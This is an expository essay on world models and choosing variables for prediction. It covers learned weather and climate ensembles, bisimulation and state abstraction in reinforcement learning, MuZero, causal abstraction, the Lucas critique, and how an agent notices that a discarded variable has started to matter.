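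A fairer test is how much probability a forecast gave to the record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to land temperatures in 2022, using operational versions of GenCast and FGN. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of heat records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physics ensemble, compared with 11–21% for GenCast and 9–17% for FGN. When London broke its record on 19 July, the temperature was above every physics member even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the learned models gave substantial probability to values near it.

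Part of this gap comes from a bias that forecasters know how to correct. After Wessel and colleagues adjusted the physics ensemble using its past errors, it missed only 9–16% of the records. But it then predicted about 40% more records than occurred, so the learned models still had better probability scores.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four learned ensembles, including FGN and a small version of GenCast, with a form of the CRPS that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the old record. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble, by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Ten days ahead, the margins shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The results for wind were less consistent, and the small GenCast did 29% worse than the physics ensemble two days ahead.

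A model can score well on extreme events mostly by being right on days when none occur. For heat that exceeded the old record by at least twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, FGN's score two days ahead was 61% better than the physics ensemble's. Yet on the 28 cases where such heat occurred, FGN's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse. The physics ensemble had predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so FGN gained by avoiding false alarms. For equally extreme cold, all four learned models did better than the physics ensemble on the events themselves.

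Which model wins can also depend on the dataset used as the truth. Wessel and colleagues counted about 620,000 record-breaking cases in ERA5 for 2022 and about 800,000 in the starting states of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts, but only about 320,000 were in both. A model trained on one dataset tends to score worse against the other. They therefore also used measurements from 5,778 weather stations. Against these, FGN's probability score for records was 10% better than the physics ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84. This is the most convincing of the comparisons, although it covers only temperature in a single year. There is good evidence that learned ensembles can predict unprecedented local heat, but the evidence is weaker for wind and for the rarest events.

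### From days to decades

The average weather and the usual size of its swings, like the averages of a gas, remain predictable when the details are not. *Neural Coarse-Graining* (2016) demonstrates this with an artificial signal that mixes two kinds of noise, one in which successive values are related and one in which they are not. Both have the same average and variance, and a slowly changing variable controls the mixture. A network that predicted its own summary of the signal, instead of the signal itself, found a variable that closely followed the mixture. The network became unreliable when the relation between successive values was too brief.

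A climate model has to get such statistics right over thousands of steps, and a low error over one step doesn't guarantee this. Suppose the true rule is

zₜ₊₁ = 0.9zₜ + noise

with just enough noise to give z a long-run variance of 1. The prediction with the least squared error is 0.9zₜ. No deterministic model can do better over one step. But if z starts at 1, a rollout of this model falls to 0.005 after 50 steps and then stays near zero, so it predicts a world without weather. If a model includes noise with a standard deviation 10% too small, its long-run variance is 19% too small. Real climate models don't die out in this way, because chaos keeps generating new variation, but they can still have too little of it.

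*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that most learned climate models that run step by step are trained on forecasts of only a few days, and that lower error on these forecasts doesn't ensure a smaller climate bias. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, therefore compared eight learned models over the years 1979 to 2024. Each model simulated the atmosphere given the observed sea temperatures. The researchers did not allow carbon dioxide as an input, because a network could use its steady rise to infer the date and memorize when each El Niño happened. The learned models reproduced the historical climate as well as a conventional physics model, although some underestimated the warming trend.

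A model can match the average climate and still produce the wrong amount of variation around it. Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, measured how much simulations of the same model differ from one another in a given month. For air temperature over land, the variance was 2.84 K² in five physics models and 2.37 K² in five learned ones, about a sixth less. The other two learned models, both based on diffusion, had a variance of 0.91 K².

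Probabilistic training is therefore not enough to produce realistic long-term variation. One of the two, cBottle, doesn't step forward from one state to the next. If it lacks weather patterns that persist from day to day, that could make its monthly averages too similar, but Landsberg and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The hottest 1% of months were also more than 1 K hotter in the physics models than in the five learned ones. Too little random variation in the learned models explains only a small part of this difference. Landsberg and colleagues attribute 86% of it to the atmosphere responding more weakly to sea temperatures and the seasons in the learned models. The physics models aren't a reliable standard, because they vary more than ERA5 does, and by a larger margin than the learned models fall short of it. The learned models have an advantage in this comparison, since they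 were trained on ERA5.

Both groups of researchers also examined simulations with the oceans uniformly 2 K warmer, a condition outside the learned models' training data. Physics models predict that land warms more than the sea in this case. The learned models' land temperatures differed from one another about twice as much as they had under historical conditions, and two of the models, ACE2.1-ERA5 and cBottle, simulated cooling over much of the world's land.

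## Which variables matter for a goal

Forecasters score a weather model on every variable at every place, but an agent has to choose variables that suit its goal. As at the fork in the road, relevance is separate from predictability. A driver waiting to turn across oncoming traffic meets all four combinations:

| | Relevant to the turn | Irrelevant to the turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable** | When the traffic light, which runs on a fixed timer, will change | Where the buildings beside the road will be |
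| **Hard to predict** | Whether the approaching car will turn off before the junction | How the leaves will move |

A variable is relevant to a goal if its value affects how well some action would serve that goal. Suppose the approaching car is equally likely to turn off or carry straight on. Pulling out gains 1 point if the car turns off and loses 100 if it doesn't, while waiting scores 0. A driver who doesn't know what the car will do should wait. A driver who knew could pull out only when the car was going to turn off, and would score 0.5 on average, so this one bit of information is worth half a point. The exact motion of the leaves would take far more bits to describe, and knowing it wouldn't improve the driver's score.

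Predicting everything an agent will observe may not be enough either. Two situations can have the same forecast of all future observations but different best actions (Kim, 2026, *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*). This can happen when the observations don't include the reward, as when a salesperson never sees which sales earn a commission.

### Rewards and bisimulation

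Researchers in *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn from rewards, usually describe an agent's problem as a *Markov decision process* (MDP). An MDP has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a probability p(s′ | s, a) for each next state, and a *reward* r(s, a), which is a number that scores taking action a in state s. A *policy* π is a rule for choosing actions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward the agent can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less:

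v_π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If it is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35% as much as an immediate one. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives each task its own reward function, while the transition probabilities depend only on the environment, so tasks with different goals can share one environment.

Bisimulation, which Rosas and colleagues used to shrink simulations, has a version for MDPs that compares rewards instead of outcomes. Two states s and t may share a bin if, for every action a:

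- r(s, a) = r(t, a)
- s and t have the same total probability of moving to each bin.

The conditions cover every action, so a description that works only while nobody intervenes doesn't qualify. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any grouping of the states and splits the groups only as far as the second condition requires. Starting from groups of states with equal rewards gives the coarsest bisimulation.

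For example, a robot moves around a two-by-two grid with a charger in the top right cell. A television in the room shows one of 1,000 pictures, chosen at random at each step, so there are 4,000 states. The robot can go up, down, left or right, and stays put if it hits a wall. It earns a reward of 1 for each step it begins at the charger.

1. Group the states by reward. The 1,000 states with the robot at the charger form one bin, and the other 3,000 form another.
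2. Check the moves. Going right from the top left cell leads to the charger, as does going up from the bottom right. No single move from the bottom left does. The large bin therefore splits into three.
3. Check again. Each action now takes all 1,000 states in a bin to the same bin, so the algorithm stops.

The four remaining bins are the robot's four positions, so the coarse state no longer includes the television. It would also exclude the television if the pictures came in a fixed order, because the algorithm tests for relevance, not predictability. But if a cat wandered at random and blocked the robot's way, the coarse state would have to include the cat's position, however hard it was to predict.

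The reward condition also excludes some self-consistent but useless descriptions. For example, it excludes a description that keeps only the television's picture, because that description doesn't record whether the robot is at the charger.

### Discarding more than bisimulation allows

Bisimulation keeps everything that affects the dynamics of the bins, but an agent may need less. In 2006, Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted the alternatives into five levels. They summarize what each level guarantees in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*. In the table, planning means computing a policy from a model of the merged states, and *Q-learning* means estimating the value of each action from experience, without a model.

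| What merged states must have in common | Does planning find the best policy? | Does Q-learning find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics (bisimulation) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of each action if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its estimates may never settle |
| The best action | Not always | Not always |

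Each step down the table discards information that a new goal might require. A bisimulation works for any new reward that depends only on the bins and the action. If someone moves the charger to the bottom left cell, the robot can plan a new route using the same four positions. But if its new goal is to press a button when a certain picture appears, it needs variables the bisimulation dropped.

The second level keeps average rewards but not the probability of each reward. Suppose one door leads to a prize of 1, another leads to a prize of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and nothing the robot does afterwards changes the prize. Standing at either door has the same value under every policy, so this level can merge the two states. But if the robot's new goal is to get a prize of at least 1, the first door always succeeds and the second succeeds only half the time.

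At the third level, the values only have to match for a robot that acts optimally after its next move. Suppose two corridors are equally good routes to the charger, but one passes a staircase that such a robot would never take. This level can merge the entrances to the two corridors. If the robot later has to go downstairs, its coarse state won't record which entrance it is at.

Walsh and colleagues illustrate the last two levels with a robot on a grid, whose state includes its X and Y position, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the present colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. Neither is ever the best action. Preserving the value of every action requires X, Y and the colour, but preserving only the best action and its value requires X and Y. If the colour and the counter each have 100 possible values, the number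 of states per position falls from 10,000 to 100 and then to 1. Dropping the colour also discards the penalty for changing it, which the robot would need to know if a new goal called for a particular colour.

In this example, the final level keeps only X, and a planner that uses only X arrives at a worse policy. This can happen at a fork between two halls, one leading to a prize of 1 and the other to a prize of 10. The best action in both halls is to walk forward, so this level can merge them. A planner at the fork then cannot distinguish the better hall from the worse one.

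Of the five levels, the fourth is the coarsest that guarantees optimal planning, but finding a description at that level involves solving the original problem first. Walsh and colleagues call the time this takes "admittedly daunting", and justify it by reusing the resulting variables in other tasks from the same family. For a single task, the smaller description is of little use because the best action in every state is already known.

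Exact conditions are also fragile. If glare from the brighter pictures made the robot's moves fail slightly more often, an exact bisimulation would have to include the television's brightness. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, note that exact methods find nothing to merge when no two situations are exactly alike, and study approximate ones instead. Suppose that merged states have action values, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards, that differ by at most ε. A policy planned on the merged states then falls short of the best one by at most

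2ε/(1 − γ)²

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 10, and an ε of 0.01 limits the loss to 2. With γ = 0.99, the same ε limits the loss only to 200, which is more than the maximum value of 100, so the bound rules nothing out. Agents that plan further ahead need a much closer match for the same guarantee.

### Models that are right about value

The same reasoning applies to the predictive model. Many planning methods compute values by repeatedly applying the *Bellman update*, which replaces a function v by the immediate reward plus the discounted average of v over the next states:

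(T_π v)(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, call two models *value equivalent* if they give the same update for every policy and every function v in some chosen sets. For the door with a prize of 0 or 2, let v be the size of the prize. A model in which this door always leads to a prize of 1 is value equivalent to the truth, although that prize never occurs. The error resembles predicting that the ball will roll to the middle, but here it is harmless as long as the agent cares only about the average prize. If we add a function that equals 1 when the prize is at least 1 and 0 otherwise, the model is no longer value equivalent to the truth, because it gives 1 for this function and the true average is 0.5.

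As the sets of policies and functions grow, fewer models give correct updates for all of them, until only the true model remains. Grimm and colleagues bound how quickly this happens when the rewards are known. With 10 states and 4 actions, a model has 360 transition probabilities that can vary independently. Requiring correct updates for 5 independent functions, under policies that between them take every action, leaves at most 200 degrees of freedom, and requiring them for 10 leaves none.

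They also prove that training a model to make the observed transitions as likely as possible can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when one is available. For example, a small network trained to predict the whole room may use most of its capacity on the television and get the robot's position wrong, even though a network of the same size could have predicted the rewards exactly.

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) narrows the set of functions to the value functions of actual policies. The model of the second door satisfies this version for every policy, because no policy can change the prizes. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), this version is the closest to how MuZero learns. The survey describes such a model as a deliberate misspecification that stays correct about value even when it is wrong about what the agent will observe.

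### MuZero

DeepMind's MuZero is the best-known system of this kind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it without giving it the rules of the games it played. It works as follows:

1. An encoder turns the board or the recent screen images into a latent state.
2. A predictor takes the latent state and a possible action, and returns the next latent state and a reward.
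3. A third network estimates the value of each latent state and the probability of choosing each action there.
4. A tree search uses these networks to explore possible sequences of actions, and MuZero acts on the result.

During training, the researchers compared the predictions with recorded games over K = 5 imagined steps. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss at time t is

Lₜ = Σ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rₖ) + ℓᵛ(zₜ₊ₖ, vₖ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pₖ)], summed over k from 0 to K

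Each ℓ measures the error of one prediction. The predicted reward rₖ should match the observed reward u. The predicted value vₖ should match z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, it is the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The predicted action probabilities pₖ should match π, the probabilities the search produced. No term compares the latent state with an image, a board position or the next encoded state. MuZero can therefore drop any detail that doesn't help with these three predictions.

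MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, was given the rules. On 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041%, where 100% is the score of a human tester. The previous best system, R2D2, which learned without a model, scored 1,921%. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games and used about half as many frames. With training limited to 200 million frames, a version of MuZero that reanalyzed its old games scored 731%, compared with 431% for the best earlier system.

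The strongest evidence that the learned model is good enough to plan with comes from Go. MuZero trained with searches of about 0.1 seconds, but with searches of up to 10 seconds it still played as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator. In Atari, longer searches helped only a little and stopped helping after about 100 simulated sequences. MuZero also played Atari well with almost no search, so its scores there don't depend much on planning during play. Search during training still mattered, at least in *Ms. Pac-Man*, where a version trained without it did much worse.

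MuZero's original predictor was deterministic. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers successors including Stochastic MuZero, which adds chance outcomes, and EfficientZero, which learns from less data. Researchers still build on this work. For example, *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) adapts EfficientZeroV2 to represent a scene as separate objects. But the value-equivalent systems Kim lists, including TD-MPC2, date from 2020 to 2023, while the listed systems that predict learned representations date from 2023 to 2026. This is one author's selection, but it fits the growing interest in agents that must handle many tasks. MuZero is not trained to retain information that would matter only under a different reward.

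### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, start from what an agent can do instead of how someone trained it. They prove that if an agent is good enough at a wide range of long tasks, an outsider can recover a model of its environment by asking what it would do. They assume the following:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change.
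- The agent observes the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- A goal consists of up to n sub-goals in sequence, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with probability p. The agent may aim either for the door to open on at most k of its next 50 pushes, or for it to open on more than k, and has to indicate its choice by its first action. If p is 0.3, a competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is small and "at most k" when k is large, and will switch near k = 15. Dividing the switching point by 50 gives an estimate of p. The error of the estimate p̂ is at most

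|p̂ − p| ≤ √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The door goal has 101 sub-goals, one for the first action and two for each push. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and an event with p = 0.5, the estimate is within 0.075 of the true probability. Getting within 0.01 requires a goal with about 5,600 sub-goals. For an event with p = 0.01, the error with 101 sub-goals can be as large as 0.015, which is more than the probability itself, so the agent might not know whether the event can happen.

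The result requires long goals. If an agent only has to bring about the next state, its choices reveal at most which action is most likely to succeed. Richens and colleagues prove that these choices give no useful bound on any single transition probability.

Competence at every goal is a demanding assumption, although the proof uses only n of those goals. The researchers therefore tested agents that didn't meet this assumption, in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed some goals completely, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging, but such a small environment provides little evidence about realistic ones.

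Richens and colleagues conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. They prove that a general agent's policy contains the information in a model, but they note that this doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The theorem also doesn't cover a system like MuZero playing Go, which pursues only one goal.

### When the goals concern only a few variables

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and cannot see the full state, provided that δ is below one half. For the door, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the error bound rises from 0.075 to 0.12. The paper also shows that for agents that don't choose at random, choices between just two sequences of sub-goals are enough, and the error then shrinks faster, in proportion to (log n)/n.

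The extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". This is because the goals still refer to the true states. An agent can choose its bet with the first action, then move at random and succeed without ever knowing that it has. It needs the true transition probabilities to choose the right bet. Cifuentes points out that if the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. The result might also fail if goals rewarded speed, since moving at random is slow.

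What an agent must know therefore depends on how finely its goals distinguish states. Suppose the robot on the grid must be competent at every goal about its own position. A robot that ignores the television can be optimal at all of them. It would behave the same way whatever the odds of each picture, so nobody could recover those odds from its behaviour. But the odds of each next position depend only on the current position and the action, so the four positions meet the theorem's conditions by themselves, and the robot's policy must contain a model of how its position changes.

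With the cat in the room, the chance that a move succeeds depends on where the cat is, so the robot's current position and move are no longer enough to predict its next position. A robot whose goals concern only its own position may then need to track the cat to succeed. Shalizi and Moore's procedure for completing a set of observables would add the cat's position for the same reason.

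## When actions or new conditions break a coarse model

A coarse model that forecasts well while an agent only watches can fail once the agent acts. As long as a system runs undisturbed, the fine-grained states in each bin tend to occur in steady proportions, and the model's probabilities are averages weighted by those proportions. An action can change the proportions in ways the coarse state doesn't reflect. The coarse model of the altered Markov chain failed this way once an experimenter chose the chain's starting state.

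### Two diets, one cholesterol level

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines suppose that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but that researchers measure only total cholesterol. The probabilities below come from their example and are invented.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of people | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
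| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Among people with medium total cholesterol, 61% have heart disease, so 61% is an accurate forecast for someone picked at random from that group. Suppose two diets each raise a person's total cholesterol from low to medium. One raises LDL and doubles the risk of heart disease from 40% to 80%, while the other raises HDL and lowers the risk from 40% to 10%. The 61% forecast is wrong for both diets, and for the HDL diet it implies that the risk rises when it falls.

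Spirtes and Scheines call manipulating a variable *ambiguous* when setting its value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. A randomized trial doesn't remove the ambiguity. If researchers assigned half of the patients to each diet, they would find an average risk of 45%, but an analysis that used only the total would not show that this figure depends on the mix of diets. Spirtes and Scheines suggest reporting either the whole range of possible effects or "can't tell".

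Ambiguity can also hide side effects. In the example, HDL causes another disease, whose risk is 20% when HDL is low and 90% when it is high. A standard algorithm that assumes unambiguous manipulations would conclude that changing total cholesterol has no effect on this disease.

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald et al., 2017) reports that early diet experiments did reach contradictory conclusions about total cholesterol, and attributes them to this ambiguity. But HDL's protective role is less certain than the example assumes. Several drugs that raise HDL have failed to prevent heart disease in large trials, so the HDL level may itself be an ambiguous variable.

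### Adding actions to the test

Rubenstein and colleagues turn the lesson into a requirement. Let i be an action on the fine-grained system and ω(i) the coarse action that stands for it. If P and Q are the probabilities in the fine-grained and coarse models, and φ is the coarse-graining map, then

φ(P after i) = Q after ω(i), for every allowed action i

On the left, the agent acts on the full system and then coarse-grains the result, while on the right it coarse-grains first and then acts in the coarse model. This is the same commuting condition as before, except that several fine-grained actions can share one coarse action. Both diets count as "set the total to medium", so the left side gives 80% for one diet and 10% for the other, while the right side gives a single number for both.

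If LDL and HDL had the same effect on heart disease, total cholesterol would be a valid coarse variable. Rubenstein and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear systems, an average can replace a group of variables if each of them has the same total effect on the outcomes. When a description fails, the agent can keep more variables or distinguish more actions. For example, pushing a mug near its base slides it, while pushing it near the rim may tip it over. A robot can treat these as two actions without keeping any more detail about the mug.

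The requirement also covers combinations of actions. Suppose lamp A is always on unless switched off, and a coarse model keeps only the number of lamps lit out of A and B. Switching off B fixes the number at one, and then switching off A fixes it at zero. The second action adds to the first in the detailed model, but in the coarse model "set the number to zero" contradicts "set the number to one", so a planner using the coarse model would wrongly treat the first step as one to undo. Rubenstein and colleagues therefore require that actions which can be combined in the detailed model can also be combined in the coarse one.

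Researchers call the study of such relations between models *causal abstraction*. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) object that the 2017 definition is too permissive because it lets a modeller freely choose which coarse action stands for which detailed one. Suppose a switch controls a lamp in one model, and the only allowed action is to set the switch. In another model the two are unconnected, but the only allowed action turns both on or both off. Each model then counts as an exact transformation of the other, although the switch affects the lamp in only one of them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) similarly argues that comparing models on fewer actions establishes a weaker connection between them.

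Beckers and Halpern instead let the coarse-graining map determine the coarse action. An action counts as setting a coarse variable only if it fixes that variable's value and leaves the other coarse variables open. In their election example, a coarse model keeps the number of yes votes in each of three groups of 33 people. This works for a campaign that can only choose which advertisements to run, because each advertisement affects everyone in a group alike. Persuading one particular voter has no coarse counterpart, because that group's total could still be anything from 1 to 33.

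A coarse model can also work for some actions and fail for others. Suppose a model keeps only an object's kinetic and potential energy. A 1 kg object moving at 4 metres per second, 4 metres up, has the same two energies as a 4 kg object moving at 2 metres per second, 1 metre up. If someone sets the mass of each to 4 kg without changing its speed or height, the lighter object's energies quadruple and the heavier one's stay the same, so the model can't predict the result from the energies alone. Beckers and Halpern show that the model works again if the agent must always set mass, speed and height together. Bisimulation has the same limitation, since it checks every action on a specified list but no others.

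### Pistons and single molecules

The variables needed to model a gas depend on the actions being considered. For someone who moves a piston, pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict the result. Slowly halving the volume of air in an insulated cylinder, starting at 20 °C and atmospheric pressure, heats it to about 114 °C and raises the pressure to 2.6 atmospheres. Almost every microstate with those starting values leads to this result.

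Even with a piston, though, "double the volume" can have two different results. Doubling the volume slowly cools the air from 20 °C to about −51 °C, because the molecules lose energy as they push the piston outwards. If the piston jerks away faster than the molecules can follow, they don't push it, and the air settles back at 20 °C. The engineer therefore has to specify the speed as well as the change in volume.

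In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined a being that could see individual molecules and operate a small door between two halves of a box, letting fast molecules through to the right and slow ones to the left. If the being sorted argon at 20 °C until the faster half of the molecules were on the right, that side would settle at about 190 °C and the left at about −150 °C. A machine that opened the door equally often, but at random moments, would leave the temperatures equal. The gas starts at the same pressure and temperature in both cases, so these variables can't predict what the being will achieve. Producing the temperature difference also releases heat when the being erases its records of the molecules' speeds.

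Rosas and colleagues point out that it is almost impossible to change the momentum of one chosen molecule in a glass of water, but easy to warm the whole glass. Temperature and pressure are therefore suitable variables for agents with ordinary tools. An agent that gains more precise tools may need finer variables, even if the water hasn't changed.

### The Lucas critique

Coarse models in economics discard people's expectations, among other details. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that this undermines the use of forecasting models to choose policies. The models summarize people's decisions, which depend partly on the policies they expect, so a new policy changes the relations in the model. Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over short periods but denied that this supported using them to choose policies.

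His best-known example is the *Phillips curve*, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. Suppose a seller sees the price of her goods rise. She can't tell at once whether demand for her goods has grown or all prices have risen, so she assumes some of each and produces more. Output then depends on the part of inflation that sellers did not expect:

output above trend = θβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

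Here β measures how strongly sellers respond to a higher relative price. The other parameter is θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected.

Suppose θβ is 0.5 and sellers expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output to 1% above its trend. An economist who recorded only inflation and output might recommend keeping inflation at 4%, but once sellers expect 4%, output returns to its trend. Like a medium cholesterol total, 4% inflation is ambiguous, because sellers may or may not have expected it. The slope θβ can also change. If β is 1 and σ² rises from τ² to 9τ², θβ falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

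The standard historical case is the United States in the 1970s. Lucas and Thomas Sargent write that the leading models of 1970 linked sustained inflation of 4% to unemployment below 4%, and that many economists recommended inflation on this basis (quoted in *what did lucas and sargent mean*, 2015). They note that the country instead had its highest unemployment since the 1930s (quoted in Cochrane, *lucas and sargent revisited*, 2014).

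Oil prices also soared in that decade, so this isn't a clean test. According to Francesco Sergi, Keynesian economists replied that the parameters of their models had remained stable, and that adding supply shocks explained events more simply. Robert Solow, one of those economists, accepted that a "radical break" had occurred between the 1960s and 1970s but mocked the language Lucas and Sargent used to describe it.

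Longer records support the critique better. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith examined British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. The parameters of their wage equations shifted when inflation began to behave differently. The largest shifts came at the end of the gold standard in 1914 and the breakdown of fixed exchange rates in the late 1960s. But the First World War also began in 1914, so changed expectations may not be the only cause.

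A model with better-chosen variables can stay accurate when policy changes. Lucas's example is *permanent income*, the steady income that would be worth as much as everything a person expects to receive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that people spend 90% of it and discount the future at 5% a year. Some past rises in income were lasting and others temporary, so a model fitted to observed incomes might predict that an extra $1,000 leads to $300 of extra spending in the first year. If people know that the $1,000 will come every year, they spend $900 more. If they know it is a single payment, it adds only $50 to their permanent income, and they spend $45 more. The rule "spend 90% of permanent income" gives the correct figure in both cases, unlike the fitted model.

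A policy's effect can depend heavily on how long people expect it to last. Lucas compared an investment tax credit that firms believed was permanent with one that usually lasted a year and returned after a gap of about five years. He calculated that switching on the temporary credit could stimulate roughly 4.5 times as much investment, because firms would hurry to invest before it ended.

However, nobody can observe permanent income or expected inflation directly, and a theory about them may be wrong. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested the critique by comparing equations for inflation and output that include expected future values with equations that use only past values. The equations with past values fitted the data from 1966 to 1997 far better, and Estrella and Fuhrer found that some models built on expectations may be less stable when policy changes.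 Choosing variables for good theoretical reasons therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will remain stable under a new policy.

### When one atom matters

Errors in a gas's microstate rarely affect its averages, but some systems contain a mechanism that amplifies a single microscopic event. For example, if a Geiger counter's first click switches on a heater, the temperature of the room depends on a single radioactive decay. If the counter detects one decay a minute on average, the heater has a 63% chance (1 − e⁻¹) of being on after a minute.

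A stochastic model of the room can handle this, but a deterministic one can't. The modeller has to know that the counter controls the heater, and the model has to include whether the heater is on and the chance per second of a click. Adding the state of each atom would not improve the forecast because, as far as physicists know, nothing inside a nucleus shows when it will decay.

A mutation can do more damage, because it may have no visible effect until conditions change. Suppose two dishes each contain a billion bacteria, and one cell in one dish has a mutation that makes it resistant to an antibiotic. Without the antibiotic, the number of bacteria is enough to predict how both dishes will grow. With the antibiotic, all the bacteria in the dish without the mutation die. In the other dish, the resistant cell survives and divides every half hour, so it has about a billion descendants after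 15 hours. The agent now needs to track the number of resistant cells, which it could safely ignore before.

The number of virus-resistant cells in a bacterial culture can vary widely even when the culture is large. In 1943 Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück grew many separate cultures and counted the resistant cells in each. Many cultures had none, while a few had dozens or even more than a hundred. A cell that mutates early passes the mutation to all its descendants, so the cells are not independent and the 1/√N rule for molecules doesn't apply.

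### Noticing that a discarded variable matters

A single surprise is weak evidence against a stochastic model, because unlikely events sometimes happen. The agent should instead check whether events forecast at 61% occur about 61% of the time. If every patient in the cholesterol example is on the HDL diet, it takes about 8 patients, on average, for the evidence to favour the true risk of 10% over the forecast of 61% by 100 to 1. If every patient is on the LDL diet, it takes about 55, because the true risk of 80% is closer to the forecast.

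Repeated errors in the same direction are another warning. Lucas describes how forecasters would lower a constant in the equation after predicting too high for several periods. This kept short-term forecasts accurate but didn't identify what had changed.

Even a large change can be hard to confirm. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted a rule for the US Federal Reserve's interest rate to data up to autumn 1979, when the bank changed how it conducted policy. The rule's typical error then rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. Yet only one of their two statistical tests gave evidence of a break at that date, and the evidence was modest.

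Errors can also cancel. If 73% of the patients are on the LDL diet and 27% on the HDL diet, the average risk is 61% and the forecast looks perfect. An agent can detect these errors by carrying out the same coarse action in several ways and comparing the results. It can also store some of the detail it normally discards and check whether that detail predicts its errors, as the cat's position would predict the robot's failed moves.

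Before acting, an agent can compare predictions from several separately trained world models. Predictions from the climate models that Henn and colleagues compared, for example, differed more when the oceans were warmer than in the training data. Such disagreement suggests that conditions are unfamiliar, but agreement doesn't show that the models are right. Networks trained only on cholesterol totals would all predict 61% for both diets. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, lists moving from observation to intervention among the current challenges for world models.

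Past data can't reveal a variable that will matter only under an action nobody has tried. Estrella and Fuhrer note that a model that held up through earlier policy changes may still fail at the next one. A small trial can help, but it can miss rare details. If a doctor tested the antibiotic on a thousandth of the dish with one resistant cell, the sample would miss that cell 99.9% of the time.

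## Choosing the level: time horizon, cost and observer

A system can have several self-consistent descriptions. The air in a room can be described by its density, flow and temperature at each point, or much more coarsely by its average temperature. Both descriptions pass the test for self-consistency to a good approximation, so the choice between them depends on how far ahead the agent wants to predict, how much it can compute, and what it wants to know.

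### How far ahead

Suppose someone claps in a living room. The sound crosses five metres in about 15 milliseconds, and predicting the pressure at a listener's ear during that time requires knowing the position and shape of the wave. But furniture and curtains absorb sound, and after about half a second only a millionth of the clap's energy is left. An hour later the clap has no measurable effect on the room. The room's temperature by then depends on the heater, the weather and the windows, which hardly change in 15 milliseconds.

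A variable that changes on a much shorter timescale than the forecast horizon generally no longer depends on its starting value by the end of the forecast, so the agent can replace it with an average or with noise. The agent can treat a variable that changes much more slowly as constant. It has to predict the variables in between, along with any brief event that has a lasting effect, such as a mutation. Turbulence has a continuous range of timescales, so no horizon separates its variables cleanly into these groups.

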